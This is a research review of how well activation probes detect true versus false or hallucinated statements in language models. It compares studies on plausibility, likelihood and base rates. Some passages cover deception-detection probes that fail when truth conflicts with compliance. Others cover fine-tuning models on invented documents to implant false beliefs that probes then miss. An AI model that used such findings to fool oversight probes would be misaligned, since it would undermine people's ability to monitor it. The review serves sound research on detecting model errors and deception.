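This probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, even though it appears to perform very well. If the experimenter keeps only questions that the model gets right half the time, the probe's AUC falls to 0.5. Servedio and colleagues selected questions in a way that removes almost all differences in difficulty for the model. Obeso and colleagues did not filter their questions this way, so their probes could use those differences.

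Some evidence suggests that the signal exists in real data. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) lists features of the question alone, such as its subject area and whether it is multiple-choice, that help predict whether the answer will be right. The table above also supports this. On unfiltered TriviaQA questions, the 8B model's token entropy alone reaches 0.94, higher than the linear probe. Since such a simple measure of uncertainty does so well, the test must contain many easy cases.

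The questions that pass the filter may also be unusually hard for a probe. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that come from a strong but misleading association with the subject from those that don't. The first kind overlaps with correct answers in the model's activations, because the model produces both from what it has learned about the subject. Lancelot, Guinevere's lover in the legend, is a wrong answer of this kind to a question about her husband. If a model gets a question right only some of the time, it has probably learned something about the subject, so many of its wrong answers should be of this kind.

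Questions that a model answers correctly about half the time are unusual. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) looked at questions that a model answers correctly under some rephrasings but not others. Even among these, the median share of correct answers was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

But models often make errors on facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model chose between two candidates for each question, and also answered separate questions about the two facts that decided the choice. For about 61% of its wrong choices, it answered both separate questions correctly. So although Servedio and colleagues' test is narrow, it isolates an important kind of error.

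Model size explains much less. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scores 0.85 on the 8B model's long answers and 0.87 on the 70B model's, and the 8B model is barely larger than the two that Servedio and colleagues used. But it is newer, and models of similar size can differ greatly. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on five models' own answers to three sets of questions. The average AUC was 0.78 for the original Llama 7B, 0.88 for Vicuna 7B (a retrained version of Llama 7B), and only 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.92 that Obeso and colleagues report for the same model on TriviaQA. The two studies used different questions, layers and tokens, any of which could matter.

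Scoring entities instead of whole claims probably makes the task easier too. The probe reads the tokens that may be wrong, whereas SAPLMA reads only the last token of the sentence. In "Lancelot was married to Guinevere", the wrong name comes first and the last word is the same as in a true sentence. An invented citation or name may also be easier to detect than a false link between two real people. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are false links of this kind and that their method does not reliably catch them. However, their good results on MATH suggest that the probes do not depend on entities alone.

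Someone could separate these explanations by scoring one probe twice on the same sampled answers, first across all questions and then only within each question. A much lower second score would mean that the probe mostly detects which topics the model knows.

### Does it help to train on the model's own errors?

Training on model-written text can't explain the gap by itself, because Servedio and colleagues also trained probes on such text. It made little difference for OPT, where probes trained on the model's own answers to other questions averaged 56% to 58% on its TriviaQA answers, against 54% to 58% for probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements.

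Suresh and colleagues found that the way training answers are sampled had a larger effect. They first trained probes on one answer to each question, which the model wrote by always choosing its most probable token. Adding several randomly sampled answers to the training set raised the linear probe's AUC on new sampled answers by 0.01 to 0.13 across all five models. On answers written the first way, AUC changed by no more than about 0.02 in either direction.

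CH-Wang and colleagues compared natural and artificial errors directly. Their natural errors came from text that Llama 2 13B wrote from a given source, in three tasks: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation and describing restaurants. For the artificial errors in the summaries, they used an existing collection of human-written summaries that people had edited to contradict the article. In the other two tasks, they left the human-written response alone and changed the source. For example, they changed the description of Elvis Presley in one source from one of the most significant cultural icons of the 20th century to one of its least well-known musicians, so the source no longer supported a reply about his fame.

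The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged. F1 depends on how common errors are, so the table also includes a random guesser tuned to maximize F1 on the natural data.

| Task | Trained on natural, tested on natural | Trained on artificial, tested on natural | Random guesser on natural | Trained on natural, tested on artificial | Trained on artificial, tested on artificial |
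|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Conversation replies | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In every task, artificial errors were easier to detect than natural ones when probes were trained and tested on the same kind of error. But probes trained on artificial errors did poorly on natural ones. They were no better than random guessing for restaurant descriptions and only slightly better for conversation replies. In these two tasks, probes trained on natural errors detected both kinds well. News summaries were an exception, with an F1 of 0.17 in one direction when probes were trained on one kind of error and tested on the other, perhaps because the people who made the edited summaries followed different rules about what counts as an error.

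This comparison changes two things at once, since people wrote the artificial examples and the model wrote the natural ones. It also tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Still, the pattern resembles the one for long and short answers. A probe trained on harder, more realistic material usually works on easier material, but not vice versa.

Liu and colleagues' results complicate the answer. They trained probes on 41 datasets of right and wrong responses, and the probed model wrote none of these responses. The wrong ones were random alternatives, edited text or falsehoods that GPT models had written to be convincing. The probes averaged about 70% accuracy on kinds of task they had not trained on, compared with 54% after training on TruthfulQA alone. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, and training on ten examples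 per dataset worked nearly as well as training on 800.

On TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues' probes reached 71% to 72% with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Servedio and colleagues got at most 59% with the base version on questions from the same benchmark. But in Liu and colleagues' test, the right answers came from the benchmark and the wrong ones from GPT-4, so differences in style could have raised the probes' scores. A simple threshold on the answer's probability reached 69%.

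### Reading text that another model wrote

Obeso and colleagues tested probes with five models and found that they mostly still work on text from other models. They should fail on such text if they detected only a model's internal signs of guessing. Probes with adapters typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on another model's answers. Other models had also written about 15,000 of the 25,000 examples used to train the main probes. In an earlier study, CH-Wang and colleagues passed Llama 2 13B's text through the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in detection.

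In Obeso and colleagues' tests, larger models were better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to check. One would expect both results if the reading model uses its own factual knowledge, but they do not rule out simpler cues that any model could pick up from the text, such as an obscure topic or a suspiciously specific date.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed a detector that relies on this ability. An "observer" model reads a source, a question and a finished response without generating any text. They average its middle-layer activations over the response and fit a logistic regression to predict whether the response contains anything the source does not support. As in CH-Wang and colleagues' work, the probe predicts support rather than truth, and the observer's input includes the evidence.

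Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on 15,090 responses with human labels and tested it on 2,700 more, all written by six models from 2023. With four different observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUC was between 0.88 and 0.89. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained unsupported content gave AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73. To check that the probe did not depend on having seen a particular writer, they left each of the six models out of training in turn. They report that this lowered AUC by about 0.02 at most. Switching to a different benchmark had a larger effect, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

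Two other comparisons by Rathmayr and colleagues bear on the gap between the earlier studies. Averaging over the whole response beat reading a single token near its end by at least 0.10 AUC, which suggests that SAPLMA loses information by using only the last token, at least on longer text. Probes trained on far more examples of the wrong kind, at least 100,000 short answers with no source to check them against, also did badly, scoring between 0.64 and 0.72. Those probes differed in some other settings, but a gap of at least 0.08 remained after they removed the largest of those differences.

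Their data also show how pooling easy and hard cases raises a score. The share of responses with unsupported content ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a probe can raise its pooled score just by recognising text that resembles a weak model's. The best observer's AUC was 0.89 with all six models together, but averaged 0.86 when Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model separately. For GPT-4 alone it was 0.81. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained unsupported content, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 the probe's F1 for GPT-4 was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall.

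## How can plausible falsehoods lower a probe's score?

Many of the false sentences in template data are absurd, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect absurdity as well as falsehood. Language models rarely write absurd sentences, so detecting absurdity stops helping on model-written text, and the probe's score falls. A small calculation shows how far the score could fall and how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

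### Two cues that go together

Some of the false statements that Azaria and Mitchell drew at random are absurd, such as one that gives the whale "a long, tubular snout, large ears" and an ability to dig up termites. Others are less obviously wrong. "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" is false, but most people would have to look it up. Still, the random errors seem to have been less plausible, both to people and by the models' own probabilities. When Servedio and colleagues replaced them with errors chosen for low perplexity, the average perplexities of true and false statements moved closer together.

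In data like this, true statements are mostly plausible and false ones mostly aren't. Training rewards a probe only for matching the labels, so the probe can use truth, plausibility or both. If two cues agree on every training example, the labels fit both equally well. The failed probe in *The Truth Was Never Gone* had a different second cue, the answer the model was supposed to give. On trials where that answer was false, the probe's AUC was 0.006, meaning it put almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe whose training included such trials reached an AUC of 1.000.

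A model's own errors, by contrast, are usually plausible to the model, and often to people too. When Azaria and Mitchell asked GPT-4 to complete "Pluto is the smallest", it added "dwarf planet in our solar system". Pluto is actually one of the two largest, but many readers would believe the statement. If most of a model's falsehoods are like this, plausibility no longer separates them from its true statements.

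### A worked example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a statement's score rises by 1 if it is true and by 1 if it is plausible to the model. The score also includes random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, a plausible truth scores 2, a surprising truth or a plausible falsehood scores 1, and an absurd falsehood scores 0.

If template data consists of equal numbers of plausible true statements and absurd false ones, their average scores are 2 and 0 respectively, so the best threshold is the midpoint, 1. A true statement scores above 1 unless noise lowers its score by more than one standard deviation, so 84% of true statements are above the threshold. By the same reasoning, 84% of false statements fall below it, so accuracy is 84%. For bell curves of equal width, AUC is again Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations. Here d is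 2, so AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

When the model writes the statements, the false ones are plausible too, and in this example their scores average 1. The true statements haven't changed, so 84% of them still score above the old threshold, but half of the false ones now do too. Accuracy falls to 67%, and the probe classifies 67% of the statements as true, close to the 70% or so in Azaria and Mitchell's test. AUC falls to Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Moving the threshold to 1.5, halfway between the new averages, raises accuracy only to 69%.

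A real test would contain both plausible and absurd falsehoods. Since AUC is an average over pairs, it falls in proportion to the share of falsehoods that are plausible. If half the falsehoods are plausible, the AUC is 0.84.

The bell curves are a reasonable simplification. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed the difference-of-means direction between factual and hallucinated text in three models and three datasets. Along that direction, the two groups' averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart. The formula converts those gaps to AUCs between 0.80 and 0.87, the same range they measured, even though the scores did not follow exact bell curves.

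The example may also be too optimistic in assuming that the truth cue works equally well on model-written text. Lee and colleagues' main results come from ready-made right and wrong examples. In a small pilot, they applied a direction fitted to such examples to 817 answers written by a Qwen model. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Losing the plausibility cue alone would not explain such a large drop.

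### Shifted scores and lost ranking

In the worked example, accuracy fell 17 points, from 84% to 67%. A new threshold recovers 2 of those points. It can't recover the other 15 because the scores of true and false statements now overlap more.

Other changes in the text could lower accuracy too. The table compares losing the cue with raising every score, which a change of wording might do, and with doubling the noise. In every row, half the statements are true.

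| Test data | Average score, true | Average score, false | AUC | Called true at threshold 1 | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Best threshold | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template statements | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 50% | 84% | 1 | 84% |
| Falsehoods become plausible | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 67% | 67% | 1.5 | 69% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 74% | 74% | 2 | 84% |
| Noise doubles | 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 50% | 69% | 1 | 69% |

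When every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and a new threshold restores all of the lost accuracy. Extra noise lowers AUC as much as the lost cue does in this example, but with extra noise the probe still calls half the statements true. An experimenter who reports only AUC could not tell extra noise from the lost cue.

Azaria and Mitchell gained 6 to 9 points of accuracy from a new threshold, compared with 2 in the example, so their probe's scores had probably also risen for some other reason. If every model-written score in the example rose by a further 0.5, accuracy would be 62% at the old threshold and 69% at the best one, a gain of 7 points. This still doesn't fully match their results, because the probe would then call 81% of the statements true. On Servedio and colleagues' TriviaQA answers, a new threshold did not help, which suggests that the probe no longer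 reliably ranked true answers above false ones.

No threshold can make up for a lost cue, but a different probe might. Suppose the probe's score is the sum of separate truth and plausibility readings, each contributing half of the noise variance. The table gives the accuracy of the sum and of the truth reading alone, each at its best threshold.

| Test data | Both readings | Truth reading alone |
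|---|---|---|
| Template statements | 84% | 76% |
| Model-written statements | 69% | 76% |

Training on template statements favours a probe that sums the truth and plausibility readings, because plausibility helps separate true from false statements there. On model-written text, the plausibility reading is the same on average for true and false statements, so it adds only noise. Training on plausible falsehoods would stop the probe from using it and recover 7 of the 15 points. The new probe would score lower than the old one on template statements, although it would be the better truth probe. However, Servedio and colleagues found that training on OPT's own answers made little difference on TriviaQA, so noise from the plausibility reading was probably not the main problem there.

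### How the share of true statements moves the threshold

The best threshold also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of statements that are true. If few statements are true, a middling score more often belongs to a false one, and the threshold should be higher. For two bell curves of equal width, Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, give a formula in the setting of people judging whether they have seen a faint signal. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average scores of true and false statements, σ for the standard deviation within each group and π for the share of true statements, it becomes

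best threshold = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − [σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln( π / (1 − π) ).

For the model-written statements in the example, this is 1.5 − ln(π / (1 − π)). The table shows the results for different base rates. The last column is the accuracy of giving every statement the more common label.

| Share of true statements | Best threshold | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Accuracy at best threshold | Same answer every time |
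|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.70 | 53% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 30% | 2.35 | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 67% | 69% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | −0.70 | 81% | 90.1% | 90% |

AUC is 0.76 in every row. The old threshold of 1 would be exactly right if about 62% of the statements were true, so a threshold can suit new text by luck even when the probe has lost a cue. Accuracy is not very informative when the share of true statements is very low or very high. If 10% of the statements are true, a probe with 90.1% accuracy barely improves on the 90% from calling every statement false.

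*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports this pattern for a probe that predicts whether a video-language model has seen enough evidence to answer. In seven tests, only 13% to 29% of cases were ready. Accuracy was on average 23 points lower with the old threshold than with the best one, and eight labelled videos were enough to recover 93% of that loss. The probe's ranking was useful, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.76, but even with the best threshold its accuracy was less than 3 points higher than always predicting "not ready".

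Detectors of unsupported text have the same problem. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector flagged too much text when 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations and the test data contained far fewer. Rathmayr and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 was nearly ideal across all their test responses, about 35% of which had unsupported content. The same threshold gave a low F1 for GPT-4, which had unsupported content in 9% of its responses. They advise anyone with a different base rate to set a new threshold.

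If the base rate is all that changes, labelled examples may not even be necessary. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard correction. For a probe that outputs accurate probabilities, let η be its output, p the share of true statements in training and q the share in the new text:

corrected η = (q/p) η / [ (q/p) η + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) (1 − η) ].

If half the training statements are true but only 20% of the new ones are, the correction lowers an output of 0.70 to 0.37, which changes the verdict from "true" to "false". The correction has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

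The correction works only if the new true statements resemble the old true ones and the new false statements resemble the old false ones. Plausible falsehoods break that condition. In the worked example, a statement that scores 1.5 has a 73% chance of being true in the template data but only a 50% chance in the model-written data, although half the statements are true in both. Because the base rate is the same, the formula would leave the estimate at 73% instead of lowering it to 50%.

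### What a falling AUC adds

Accuracy could fall because the base rate changed, the threshold is badly placed, or the probe ranks statements less well. AUC helps tell these causes apart. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki note in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024) that AUC doesn't change when scores are rescaled in a way that keeps their order. Tasche shows that it also doesn't change when only the base rate does. So if AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, the scores of true and false statements must have changed relative to each other.

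The cause could still be something other than plausibility, such as the extra noise in the table above. A different mix of topics can also change AUC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) gives examples in which one method ranks better on each of four tasks, but a rival ranks better on some mixtures of them. A steady AUC also doesn't mean that the probe's verdicts are usable. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUC doesn't measure whether scores work as probabilities or account for whether one kind of error is worse than another.

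An experimenter needs statements whose truth and plausibility disagree to find out whether a probe depends on plausibility. In the example, the probe trained on template statements gives surprising truths and plausible falsehoods the same average score of 1, so its AUC would be 0.5 on a test containing only these statements. The truth reading alone would have an AUC of 0.84.

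## Do truth probes track plausibility instead of truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, objected in 2023 that a truth probe may learn any property that correlates with truth in its training data, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. Such properties are hard to rule out because experimenters can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. Levinstein and Herrmann also had some evidence for their objection, since they found, as Marks and Tegmark recount, that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not".

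Later experiments support a narrower version of the objection. Some truth probes rank true answers above false ones even when the model gives the false ones nearly all of the probability, so truth probes do not simply measure how likely a text is. But most probes also respond to something besides truth. Plausibility is one candidate, though the word can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

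Human plausibility is how believable a statement seems to a person who hasn't checked it. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is plausible in this sense. Model likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the words of a statement, given everything before them. Familiarity is how closely a statement's wording resembles the model's training text, whatever the statement claims.

Believability, likelihood and familiarity often go together, but not always. Misspelling two words in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes the sentence less likely and less familiar to the model, but a reader will believe it as readily as before. Likelihood also depends on context in a way familiarity does not. After a long run of wrong answers in a conversation, a model may put nearly all of its probability on another wrong "No", even though "Yes" is at least as familiar a word.

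Perplexity measures likelihood, averaged over tokens, but researchers also use it as a stand-in for familiarity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They found that a statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences appeared in that text. Human plausibility has no such convenient measure, so the experiments below mostly infer it from how the statements were made.

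### Truth against likelihood

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their template statements and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 when the statements were negated with "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. A probe that measured likelihood would therefore tend to get the plain statements right and the negated ones wrong.

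They then deliberately trained a probe to detect likelihood. Its 10,000 training texts made no factual claims; half ended in the model's most likely next token and half in the 100th most likely. This probe did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so they had learned something beyond likelihood. Training on city statements together with their negations improved generalisation further, mostly on negated translations. In that mixture, true statements tend to be more likely than false ones in one half of the data and less likely in the other, so likelihood is little help in separating true from false.

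One of Marks and Tegmark's results fits less neatly. When they tried to flip LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false answers, the difference-of-means direction from the likelihood data moved its answers on false translations 70% of the way to those it gives for true ones. The best truth direction moved them 85% of the way. Marks and Tegmark suspect the result is related to the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood in the translations, but they list it among the questions they could not answer.

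The layer may matter as well. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain city statements is roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions later become perpendicular, and they line up only in later layers still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some layers may represent something like "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. This association tends to accompany truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. A probe on an early layer would be more likely to pick up this association.

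### Likelihood, a character's belief and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind in September 2026. They took eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and built three sets of questions in which truth runs against some other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. It then prefers the wrong answer to the next question. In all 100 pairs, the false answer was the more likely one.
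- **Persona belief.** The prompt asks the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other items demand round brackets instead.

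The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 is a reversed ranking.

| What the probe was trained on | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
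| Characters with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' repaired training set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

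The first two rows are truth probes in the sense used here, and they do very well when truth and likelihood conflict. Most of the others were built to detect lying or deception, and several of those do much worse on that test. Every earlier probe fails on compliance except the one in the second-to-last row, and its labels are reversed on ordinary answers.

The compliance test shows whether truth or compliance affects a probe's score more when the two conflict, so a probe can track truth and still have an AUC near 0. Suppose a score rises by 1 if an answer is true and by 3 if it obeys the instruction, with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the compliance test, true answers average 1 and false ones 3, so the AUC is Φ(−2/√2) = 0.08. If the score responded only to truth, the AUC would be 0.76.

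In the likelihood test, each quiz question comes with a line headed "Factual assessment" that gives the correct answer, so a probe could score 1.00 just by detecting whether the reply agrees with that line. This makes the test weaker evidence that truth probes can work without relying on likelihood, although it still shows that likelihood doesn't dominate their scores.

The results also vary a lot between models. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.96 on the likelihood test with Gemma 3 27B but 0.59 with Gemma 4 31B. On the persona-belief test, the chat-format version scored 0.00 with Gemma 3 27B and 1.00 with Gemma 4 31B. The questions within each test are nearly identical, so a small bias in either direction probably separates almost every pair. I would not read much into the exact figures, but the failures on compliance recur often enough to take seriously.

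Their repaired training set uses simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements in three formats. In the first two, the model answers a request for a fact with a plain statement or a negated one. In the third, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to any question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The false reply, "No", follows the instruction, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability shared between the two. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would therefore get these examples wrong.

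Von Klinski and colleagues point out that good scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to produce them. Two other results are more informative. The new examples don't cover a character's private beliefs, yet the AUC on the test of those beliefs rose from 0.79 to 1.00. The probe also did well on the models' own role-play answers. When the assistant's and the role's answers both appeared under the role's prompt, which made the true answer less likely and less obedient, the probe's AUC was 0.98 for Llama and at least 0.90 for both Gemma models. On Llama, the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the answers were moved to that shared prompt.

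There are probably more than three misleading cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with AUCs of at least 0.99, but scored only 0.17 on the answers under the shared prompt. Compliance may explain little about ordinary model-written statements, because right and wrong answers usually follow the instructions equally well.

### How much signal remains without the premises?

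Another way to look for a plausibility cue is to remove the information a model needs to judge truth. If a probe still works, it must be using something else. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) does this with logic problems. Qwen3-0.6B received a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually between a positive and a negative claim. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.96 on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

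The AUC was still 0.82 without the premises, even though nothing in the input then showed whether a conclusion followed. It was 0.83 with premises from a different problem. On the bell-curve conversion used earlier, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between valid and invalid conclusions, and 0.82 to about 1.3. About half the separation therefore came from the conclusions alone.

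That share depends heavily on how the false conclusions were made:

| Type of false conclusion | AUC with premises | AUC without premises |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Negated conclusion | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Same words with the roles swapped | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Villuri and colleagues describe the leftover signal as plausibility, but the probe could also be picking up the grammar of negated sentences. Swapping roles keeps the same words, and the probe needed the premises in those cases. That comparison rests on only 46 false conclusions, though the gap is large.

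They also built a task with no plausibility cue. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether it ends at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so a probe given only the position can do no better than chance, and its AUC was 0.50. When the path was included, a probe's AUC was 0.70 for paths of two or three moves and 0.58 for longer ones. So a probe can detect correctness without plausibility cues, but the small model apparently computed little of the answer on this task.

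### Do truth and plausibility share a direction?

A probe trained carefully on truth could still respond to plausibility if the model represents the two in similar ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) compares truth with logical validity, which is whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It uses "plausible" to mean true in the real world, so its plausible conclusions are statements such as "Some dogs are canines" and its implausible ones are statements such as "Some dogs are cats". It therefore doesn't show that models represent truth and plausibility in similar ways.

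Models confuse an argument's validity with the truth of its conclusion. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument that had a true conclusion, but only 61% of the valid arguments that had a false one. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each property, using the model's own verdicts as labels. In two Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, so a step along one also moves the activations about half to two thirds as far along the other. In some late layers, adding the truth direction flipped the model's verdicts on validity, and vice versa.

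Judging truth and judging validity both require a yes-or-no verdict, which alone could make their directions overlap. But the validity direction had a similarity of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the directions for two other yes-or-no judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, so the overlap seems to be specific to truth and validity. It shows that a probe for one property can partly respond to a related one, but it is not evidence that truth overlaps with how believable a statement sounds.

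### When the model has learned something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as fact. The claims ranged from the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to the believable, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. After training, an ordinary truth probe tended to classify the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims.

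In a harder test, they taught 20 false and 20 true claims to Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had not taught it, and trained probes to separate true from false across all of them. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

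Plausible claims are easier to teach a model because they conflict with less of what it has already learned, so plausibility itself may not have fooled the probes. For events after the end of its training data, the original model had learned nothing that contradicted the claims, so there may have been no sign of falsehood to detect. A probe that calls such a claim true may accurately reflect what the model has learned, which would still make it useless for catching this kind of error.

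Slocum and colleagues also found more direct evidence of a plausibility cue when they examined one of the probes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Part of the probe's score came from "normalness", meaning how statistically typical or culturally conventional a text was. They suspect this came from the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A probe can evidently learn such a cue when the training data contain it.

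### Common misconceptions

The strongest evidence that probes measure something other than likelihood comes from TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised probes with token entropy, as Obeso and colleagues did, and with two other output-based measures, P(True) and semantic entropy. P(True) is the probability the model gives to an answer being true when asked whether it is. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. The table gives the AUCs.

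| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage is specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about the same as a simple classifier based on activations. Cho and colleagues explain that a model assigns high confidence to popular misconceptions, so its output reflects the misconception rather than the truth.

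The probes had an important advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and the output measures were not. A probe could therefore have learned what distinguishes right from wrong answers in this particular dataset. It might even have learned to call plausible answers false, which would score well if the wrong answers are the ones that sound like popular beliefs.

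Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. They never split the answers to one question between training and test data. A probe that used only the length of an answer reached an AUC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths lowered the main probe's score only slightly. The main probe also scored 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen, so it had not memorised exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps the content of an answer, including whether it repeats or rejects a popular belief. A classifier trained on the full text of the answers would have been a better check.

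The probes' results on other datasets suggest that they did learn something specific to TruthfulQA. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. The clearest example is GPT-2, a small model from 2019, whose probe reached 0.80 on TruthfulQA but 0.50 on the other datasets. Such a model is unlikely to have learned which popular beliefs are wrong, so its probe probably relied on how the answers were written.

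Training probes on several datasets at once raised the newer models' AUCs on a left-out dataset a great deal, to between 0.73 and 0.91, while the GPT-2 models' AUCs stayed at 0.56 or below. This suggests that the newer models' activations contain a more general signal, which a probe trained on one dataset can easily miss.

All of these answers came from the datasets. Text that models write can contain even simpler cues. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logic problems, then used ten visible features, such as length and completeness, to predict which conclusions were correct. For the 4B model, those features reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97, while probes reached 0.82 to 0.84. The models often failed by writing fragments, and these errors can be spotted from the text alone.

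### Why familiar text can still be hard

Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements generally became harder to separate as perplexity rose, which seems to contradict the poor results on model-written statements. They tested ten models on four datasets, altering the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or more and fell steadily. They trained new probes on each altered set, so the decline was not just a failure to transfer from clean text to altered text.

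Servedio and colleagues' probes correctly classified fewer than 60% of the sentences that a model wrote itself. Based on Haller and colleagues' findings, these sentences should have been easy to classify because they are highly familiar to the model.

Haller and colleagues changed how familiar both true and false statements were. Servedio and colleagues' questions instead reduced the difference between true and false statements, because the model gave both true and false answers to the same question.

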